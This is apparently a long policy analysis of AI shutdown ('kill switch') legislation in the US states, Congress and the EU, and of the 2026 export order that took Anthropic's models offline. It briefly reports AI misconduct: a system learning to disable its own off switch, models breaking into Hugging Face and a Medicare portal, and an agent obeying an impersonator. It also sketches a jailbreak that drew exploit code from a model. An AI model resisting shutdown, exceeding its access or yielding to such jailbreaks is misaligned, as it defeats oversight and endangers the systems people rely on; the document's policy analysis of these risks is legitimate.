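Passing the bill is the slower part. By October 5, PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, listed at least 11 cosponsors but no roll-call vote. The warning dates back to at least 2016, when, as Perez recounts, the researchers Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong argued that a learning system could learn to disable its own off switch. A concrete American proposal, California's SB 1047, followed in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

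### A lighter bill and a broader plan

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to shut down a system with the company. That reduces the risk that a government will misuse the power, and the company usually knows its system best. But the company loses revenue while its model is offline, and it may not want to admit that it has lost control. On September 16, 2026, Senator Rand Paul blocked the first attempt to pass even this lighter measure without a recorded vote, which the Senate can do only if no senator objects.

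Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to work out how the state could create a kill switch. The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out in November. The state's summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), describes a system in which the state sets baseline safety standards and independent organizations test models throughout training, development and deployment. An emergency shutdown would be the last resort.

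The independent organizations would need a state licence, which they could lose if they lacked expertise or became too close to the companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a METR staff member told the state senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. One remedy it describes is for officials to assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own. The auditors would give the state unredacted findings, avoiding the problem METR had when Anthropic redacted its evidence.

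Companies would have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Unlike the federal bill, the California proposal would let officials act before an incident. The order would stay in force while a court reviewed it, unless the developer won a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate.

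The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Companies would disclose how much computing power they devote to using AI to build better AI, and the state could limit that amount to slow the process. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that such limits must be in place within nine months, because AI systems may be able to do nearly all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027.

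The recommendations need legislation to become law, and lawmakers return to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The emergency power could probably take effect soon after a bill passed, but the state would need longer to write standards and license auditors.

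### Unclear triggers and misuse

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would stop or when it would be justified. The federal bill names the official in charge and lists the possible actions, so the paper's strongest point is about justification. Almost any software sometimes does things its developer didn't intend, so a broad reading of "loss-of-control scenario" could include a customer-service agent that gives away refunds to get good ratings.

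The requirement that an order be proportionate would rule out a national shutdown over refunds but still leave the Secretary a lot of discretion. California's standard is narrower because it requires evidence of catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control. But to meet it, officials have to predict a disaster, and a developer can always dispute their prediction.

Discretion also makes abuse possible. A government could threaten to shut down a company that had criticized it, or could favour a competitor. Under the federal bill, a company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request goes to the same Secretary who issued the order, and it counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't respond within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Meanwhile the order remains in force, and the bill doesn't say when it expires.

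Supporters can reply that the government already has this power in a worse form. It used an export-control order against Anthropic's models in June. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein as saying that no coherent legal framework governs such decisions. Lieu argues in *AI already too powerful* that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law.

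This is a good argument for having a statute, but it doesn't justify the weaknesses of this one. Perez recommends that shutdown orders state their reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary, and specify what must happen before the system can restart. These conditions would limit abuse without slowing the first response.

### False assurance and damage to other services

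Adam Thierer's warning about a "false baseline of safety" applies especially to kill switches. A company could pass an inspection by showing that it can turn off its public service, even though the danger is an agent running on somebody else's server. The federal bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and has the government verify that they obeyed a shutdown order, but it doesn't itself require regular drills. According to Financial Express, Newsom's September order goes further by calling for independent organizations to verify continually that shutdown mechanisms work.

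A shutdown switch can also become a target for attackers. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece, argues that mandatory switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s US government plan for encryption hardware that would let officials read private messages, and critics feared that others would exploit the same access.

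The comparison is imperfect, because an off switch doesn't have to reveal anybody's data, and companies that host models can already turn them off. But someone who stole control of the switch could do a lot of damage, and some agents obey orders far too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative powers to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A mechanism that officials can use quickly therefore has to check who is giving the order.

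Even a legitimate shutdown can do harm if hospitals, banks or power companies depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses in general. Chemical plants have a similar problem. Stopping a process abruptly can cause the chemical release that operators want to prevent, so they shut equipment down in a set order. The federal bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but it doesn't set an order for applying its measures.

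Narrow actions and backup systems would reduce the damage only if the businesses that rely on a model have prepared. The bill doesn't require users to be warned until the order arrives, and a hospital that first learns of a shutdown at that point would have no time to build an alternative.

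## How AI safety laws are passed, blocked and postponed

In August 2024, almost two years before the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress, California's legislature voted to require AI developers to build a way to shut down their systems. The governor vetoed the bill, and the state is now working on a second plan that would do much the same thing. Opponents can also hold a bill in committee, negotiate away its strongest requirements, threaten a state with lawsuits, or get the start date postponed after the law has passed.

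### California's veto and second attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, about eight years after Orseau and Armstrong warned about off switches. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". This covered the training, the finished model and any modified versions, but only those the developer controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write down in advance when it would shut a model down, and consider how a shutdown might affect critical infrastructure.

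The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and created a state board to oversee the field. *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, also lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and describes the liability as strict, meaning developers would pay for harm even when not at fault. The bill's text is milder, requiring developers to take reasonable care.

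Both houses had passed SB 1047 by August 29, and Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading, and pointed to guidance that a federal institute was then preparing.

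Despite his objection to size, Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law uses the same threshold as the vetoed bill, 10^26 calculations, and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His demand for evidence had more effect, since the legislature drew on recommendations that a state working group on frontier models had made in the meantime.

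The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who disclose serious dangers. It has no shutdown duty, no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing a dangerous model.

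AGORA's *California SB 53*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the bill's proposal to January 7, 2025. The bill was enacted less than nine months later and took effect on January 1, 2026. The whole process took about a year, compared with 54 months for the hypothetical law used earlier. SB 53 moved quickly partly because it required little that was new. The legislature noted in the text that the major developers already published the kind of safety frameworks it requires voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

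The law also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face or when its agent got into the Medicare portal. So OpenAI would have had to report these incidents only if a model had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Even without an injury, SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the controls on it, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

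The two bills also differ in how they would be updated as the technology changes. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the computing threshold by regulation every year. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

Two other bills in California's 2025–26 session addressed the lack of outside checks. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organizations to verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. The governor's November 2026 report includes a similar plan for licensed testers.

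If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its shutdown requirement would probably have applied from January 2025. His veto therefore delayed transparency requirements by about a year and has delayed a shutdown requirement by 23 months so far.

### What happened in other states

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York was already considering a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Its legislature passed the bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for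 later ones. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's. The act takes effect in January 2027, giving companies about a year to prepare for duties they largely have in California already.

Utah's HB 286 failed without losing a floor vote. Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, wrote the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes duties much like California's: a public safety plan, incident reports within 15 days and a right for whistleblowers to sue. Large developers whose chatbots attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate.

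Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in June, with almost 70% of the vote. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to bring it back in the coming session. Even if it passes then, the letter will have delayed Utah's law by about a year.

Colorado legislated faster than any other state but lost more time. Its AI Act covered automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and did not target frontier models. Legislators introduced it in April 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it five weeks later, in May, despite having reservations. Legislators later moved the start date from February to June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department sued. Before any court ruled, and before the act had taken effect, Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, two years after signing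 the original. The replacement relies mainly on telling people when a company uses AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as complaining that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

### Federal attempts to stop the states

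Congress hasn't passed a general AI safety law, but some members have tried to use federal law to block state ones, which is called preemption. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again later that year through the annual defence bill and failed.

President Donald Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal rules.

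EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. He is right about the order itself, because only the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid rule made under one can override a state law. But an order can delay a law without being able to cancel it. A state that expects a lawsuit and the loss of federal money may weaken or drop a bill without a judge ever ruling on whether the threat was lawful.

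It is hard to know how often this has happened. Utah is the clearest case, because the letter named the bill and came shortly before it failed. Colorado might have rewritten its act anyway, since businesses had objected to it from the start and Polis shared some of their doubts. Other states have ignored the pressure. Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that year, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

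### The FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have combined preemption of state laws with federal duties. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not state laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish that from preempted. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the leaders of a Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, thought the draft couldn't even "serve as the basis for productive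 dialogue".

The House's committee system then slowed the bill. A bill goes to every committee with authority over part of its subject, and this one would have gone to as many as eight, so the sponsors split it into 11 bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), in July the science committee approved the bills sent to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". The frontier safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which he and Trahan introduced on July 23. It went to a different committee, where he hoped for a hearing in November.

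The FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 in several ways. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it sets duties in tiers:

- Every developer of a model above 10^26 calculations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would also publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
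- Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety continuously, with access to unredacted records.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use before any harm occurred. The government would have to justify the order at a hearing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. These limits address much of the criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act, whose emergency orders have no expiry date. The FRONTIER Act would also make this process the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent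 catastrophe.

In return, the July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of SB 53 and of Fiefia's bill. On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a new outline that replaced this with floor preemption, under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that the new version would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

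The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. If the FRONTIER Act becomes law, a new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing the outside organizations. Those organizations would need licences before they could begin any assessments.

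### One national standard or many

Supporters of preemption argue that a company that operates nationwide shouldn't have to follow dozens of sets of rules. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Matt Schruers, who leads the group, says that states may define AI products differently, and that the cost falls most heavily on small businesses, some of which may withdraw from the strictest states. He adds that legal duties can contradict each other, as when online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do so. Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, warns in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" could leave the country behind China.

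CCIA also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity, so it is weak evidence of either effect.

The case for a single standard is much stronger for AI regulation in general than for frontier safety. Most of those 131 laws have nothing to do with shutting down or testing the largest models. The frontier laws resemble each other closely, partly because legislators copied them. California's law, Utah's failed bill and the FRONTIER Act all use the threshold of 10^26 calculations. Where the laws differ, a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. If it reports an incident within New York's 72 hours, it has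 also met California's 15-day deadline. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, so companies can avoid duplicate reporting while the state law stays in force.

Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then settle direct contradictions between state and federal law under ordinary legal principles. Companies would have something close to a national standard if Congress matched the strongest state, but a lower federal floor would leave much of the current variation between states. There would also be disputes over which law is "more protective", for example when one state requires faster reports and another requires better audits.

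Timing is a further objection to a federal ceiling, a rule that states may not exceed. Fiefia calls three years "a lifetime in AI". At the pace METR measured, the time horizon of AI agents would double more than eight times in that period. In June 2026, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter warning that companies would use even a limited freeze to attack state laws in court. A ceiling could also leave a gap if it displaced state duties as soon as the president signed the bill, before the federal rules were written. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement applies.

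### What the new Congress can do before 2029

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI seems to have mattered in the election. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. In a survey earlier that year, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

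From January, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes, and they can order companies to hand over documents about safety incidents. They can also keep a freeze on state laws out of bills that have to pass, such as the annual defence bill, so another attempt like the one in 2025 is very unlikely to succeed before 2029.

Passing a safety law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats need four Republicans. Trump can veto any bill they pass until his term ends on January 20, 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat votes in favour. A law cancelling his executive order would also need his signature or those two-thirds majorities.

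A compromise is possible because some Republicans support safety rules. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who introduced the Kill Switch Act with Lieu, helps lead a new cross-party group on AI safety in the House. But the White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the original FRONTIER Act offered something close to that in exchange for federal duties. The change to floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal ones, removes most of what the White House would have gained. It makes the bill easier for Democrats to support and probably harder for Trump to sign.

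At a debate on December 1, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would amount to much. If Trump vetoes such a law and Congress can't override him, a new president could sign one in early 2029 at the earliest. If the rules then took 180 days, the law's main duties would start in the second half of that year, about three years after Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act.

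The states will probably act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states. New state laws could cover nearly all leading American developers, because a company that sells its model nationally usually can't avoid a large state. But each law will face the Justice Department's task force until at least 2029.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU chose a single law for all its member states, the AI Act, so it has avoided the American dispute over who may legislate. It has still been slow, and the Act's rules for different kinds of AI start on different dates.

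The EU's AI Act originally focused on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. One serious warning about such systems came in May 2016, when ProPublica journalists reported that software American courts used to predict reoffending wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it on June 13, 2024, and it entered into force on August 1.

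When the EU's AI Act entered into force, it became part of EU law, but almost none of its duties applied yet. Bans on a few practices began in February 2025. Duties on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. Developers must document these models, and those with the largest must also test for and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

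Rules for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems, to December 2, 2027. The deadline for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and toys was postponed by a year, to August 2, 2028. The amendment also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, from December 2026.

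The amendment that postponed the EU's older AI rules kept the duties on general-purpose models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also strengthened the AI Office, which now also supervises many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect the company and impose continuing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

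The postponed duties include a fail-safe, the "stop" button. It is part of the high-risk rules, so companies do not have to provide it until December 2027 at the earliest.

The table measures the delays from the proposal to the day when an authority can enforce the rule. The months are rounded.

| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | Enforceable | Enactment delay | Implementation delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
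| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | None | None |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 months | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 months | 12 months |
| Colorado's original AI Act | April 2024 | May 2024 | Never; replaced in May 2026 | 1 month | None |
| US FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Not adopted | Not yet | Over 4 months so far | None yet |
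| EU duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 38 months | 26 months |
| EU duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027, was August 2026 | 38 months | 42 months, was 26 |
| EU duties on high-risk AI in products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028, was August 2027 | 38 months | 50 months, was 38 |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took more than five years, and those for stand-alone high-risk systems will have taken more than six and a half. Both took longer than the 54 months of the hypothetical law. California's SB 53 took a fifth as long as the general-purpose rules, but it mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans, while the EU rules specify what companies must assess and give a regulator the power to investigate.

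The first of these EU figures is a little unfair. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, because few people then expected chatbots to matter so much. Parliament and the governments added rules for these models during the negotiations, which lasted long enough for them to notice that the technology had changed. If the EU had finished the law in 18 months, it would probably have needed another law for the models that now cause the most concern.

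### The case for postponing the high-risk rules

The high-risk duties are broad. For instance, they require a system to be accurate and robust, but leave the details for each product to technical standards. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the law. If there is no approved standard, the company has to interpret the duties itself, and the regulator may disagree.

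Those standards were late. Armangau reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that many governments had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the act. Some systems need a certificate from an independent testing body before they go on sale, and the missed deadline held up certification because a national authority must first approve the testing bodies. As a result, on August 2, 2026, some companies could have been required to get a certificate that nobody was able to issue.

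This is a good argument for some postponement, particularly for small companies that can't pay lawyers to interpret a vague duty. The Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. The EU took 38 months to adopt the duties and only about eight to postpone them, though a short amendment is easier to agree on than a whole law.

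Critics reply that the delay will harm consumers. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warns that a biased model could deny people loans without their ever knowing why. The European consumer organization BEUC described the proposal as deregulation that almost exclusively benefits large technology companies. CCIA thought the proposal did not go far enough. The group also wanted the EU to raise the computing threshold above which a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk, which would have exempted some models from the strictest duties.

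In its complaint, BEUC underrates the practical problem, since a small software company also needs to know what the law requires. Norwood is right about who bears the risk in the meantime. The EU could have compromised by starting the high-risk duties that don't depend on a finished standard in August 2026 and postponing the rest. For example, a company can keep records of what its system does, and give an operator a way to stop it, before experts have agreed on how to measure accuracy.

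The rules will also reach most systems later than the new dates suggest. A system on the market before its deadline stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The exemption covers a whole type of system, so a company that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones after the deadline without meeting the new duties. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The longer the postponement, the more systems will qualify for the exemption, which also gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline.

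The amendment directs the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, and to request unified standards so that manufacturers don't have to follow two sets. Combining them should make compliance easier, but it also gives the standards bodies more to agree on before December 2027. If they are late again, companies will be able to make the same argument for another postponement and cite the earlier one as a precedent.

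## Emergency use of powers governments already have

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic take two of the world's most capable AI models offline in a single evening. The department needed only a letter under an export statute that Congress had passed in 2018. By comparison, California's SB 53 took about a year, which was fast for a new law.

### Three days from release to withdrawal

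Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak), and the government learned of it.

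Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday, June 12. According to a source close to the company cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it took both models offline for everyone within hours.

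Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had stronger safeguards, probably because officials could vet a list of organizations but not the general public. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

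### The dispute over the reasons

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been at a wellness retreat that day. Semafor reported a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China.

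Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The model had found several software weaknesses this way and had written code to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same task, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

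These are the company's own tests, and it had a lot of money at stake. But the government hasn't published evidence that contradicts them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reports. When lawmakers asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that Fable 5's safeguards are extraordinarily strong. The researchers could believe that and still worry about one hole in the safeguards, but outsiders can't tell how serious CAISI thought the hole was.

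### An export law applied to a chatbot

Export controls usually apply to goods that leave the country, such as advanced chips. They also cover technology, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This is why the order applied to Anthropic's own staff. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without publishing a draft rule or asking for comments. Kessler said that such letters also don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

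The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But the order applied to foreigners from every country, which the firm calls unprecedented.

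It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

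The department could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, however, considers the legal framework at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology.

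No court decided whether the order was legal. Legion, which makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on June 23. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). Legion dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The order lasted 18 days, too short a time for a lawsuit to test it, so the government could send another such letter without anyone knowing whether it is legal.

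### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI received a request instead of an order. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

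A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission, pointing in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) to a June 2 executive order that bars compulsory licensing of AI models and leaves release timing to the companies. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. Two weeks after Fable 5 disappeared, OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to whatever the government asked.

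### What a fast order can achieve

The June order is good evidence that a government can have a hosted frontier model withdrawn within hours. In the earlier invented example, a rule under an existing power took 18 months at best, but this model was withdrawn three days after its release. The speed was partly luck, since another company had found the jailbreak and officials heard about it almost at once. Anthropic also obeyed immediately, although it disagreed with the order.

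The government also got some concessions. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

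However, an export order is poorly suited to stopping an AI system that escapes its developer's control, because it restricts who may use a model and doesn't stop the model from running. Anthropic's American employees could have kept using both models throughout. Such an order would have done little to stop the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI test.

Export controls are also no use against open-weight models. The rules exempt widely published software, and such models have so far avoided export restrictions, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. If Kimi K2.7 can do the things that alarmed officials about Fable 5, an attacker could have switched to it on the evening of June 12. Meanwhile, the order took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to protect computer systems, including some in allied countries.

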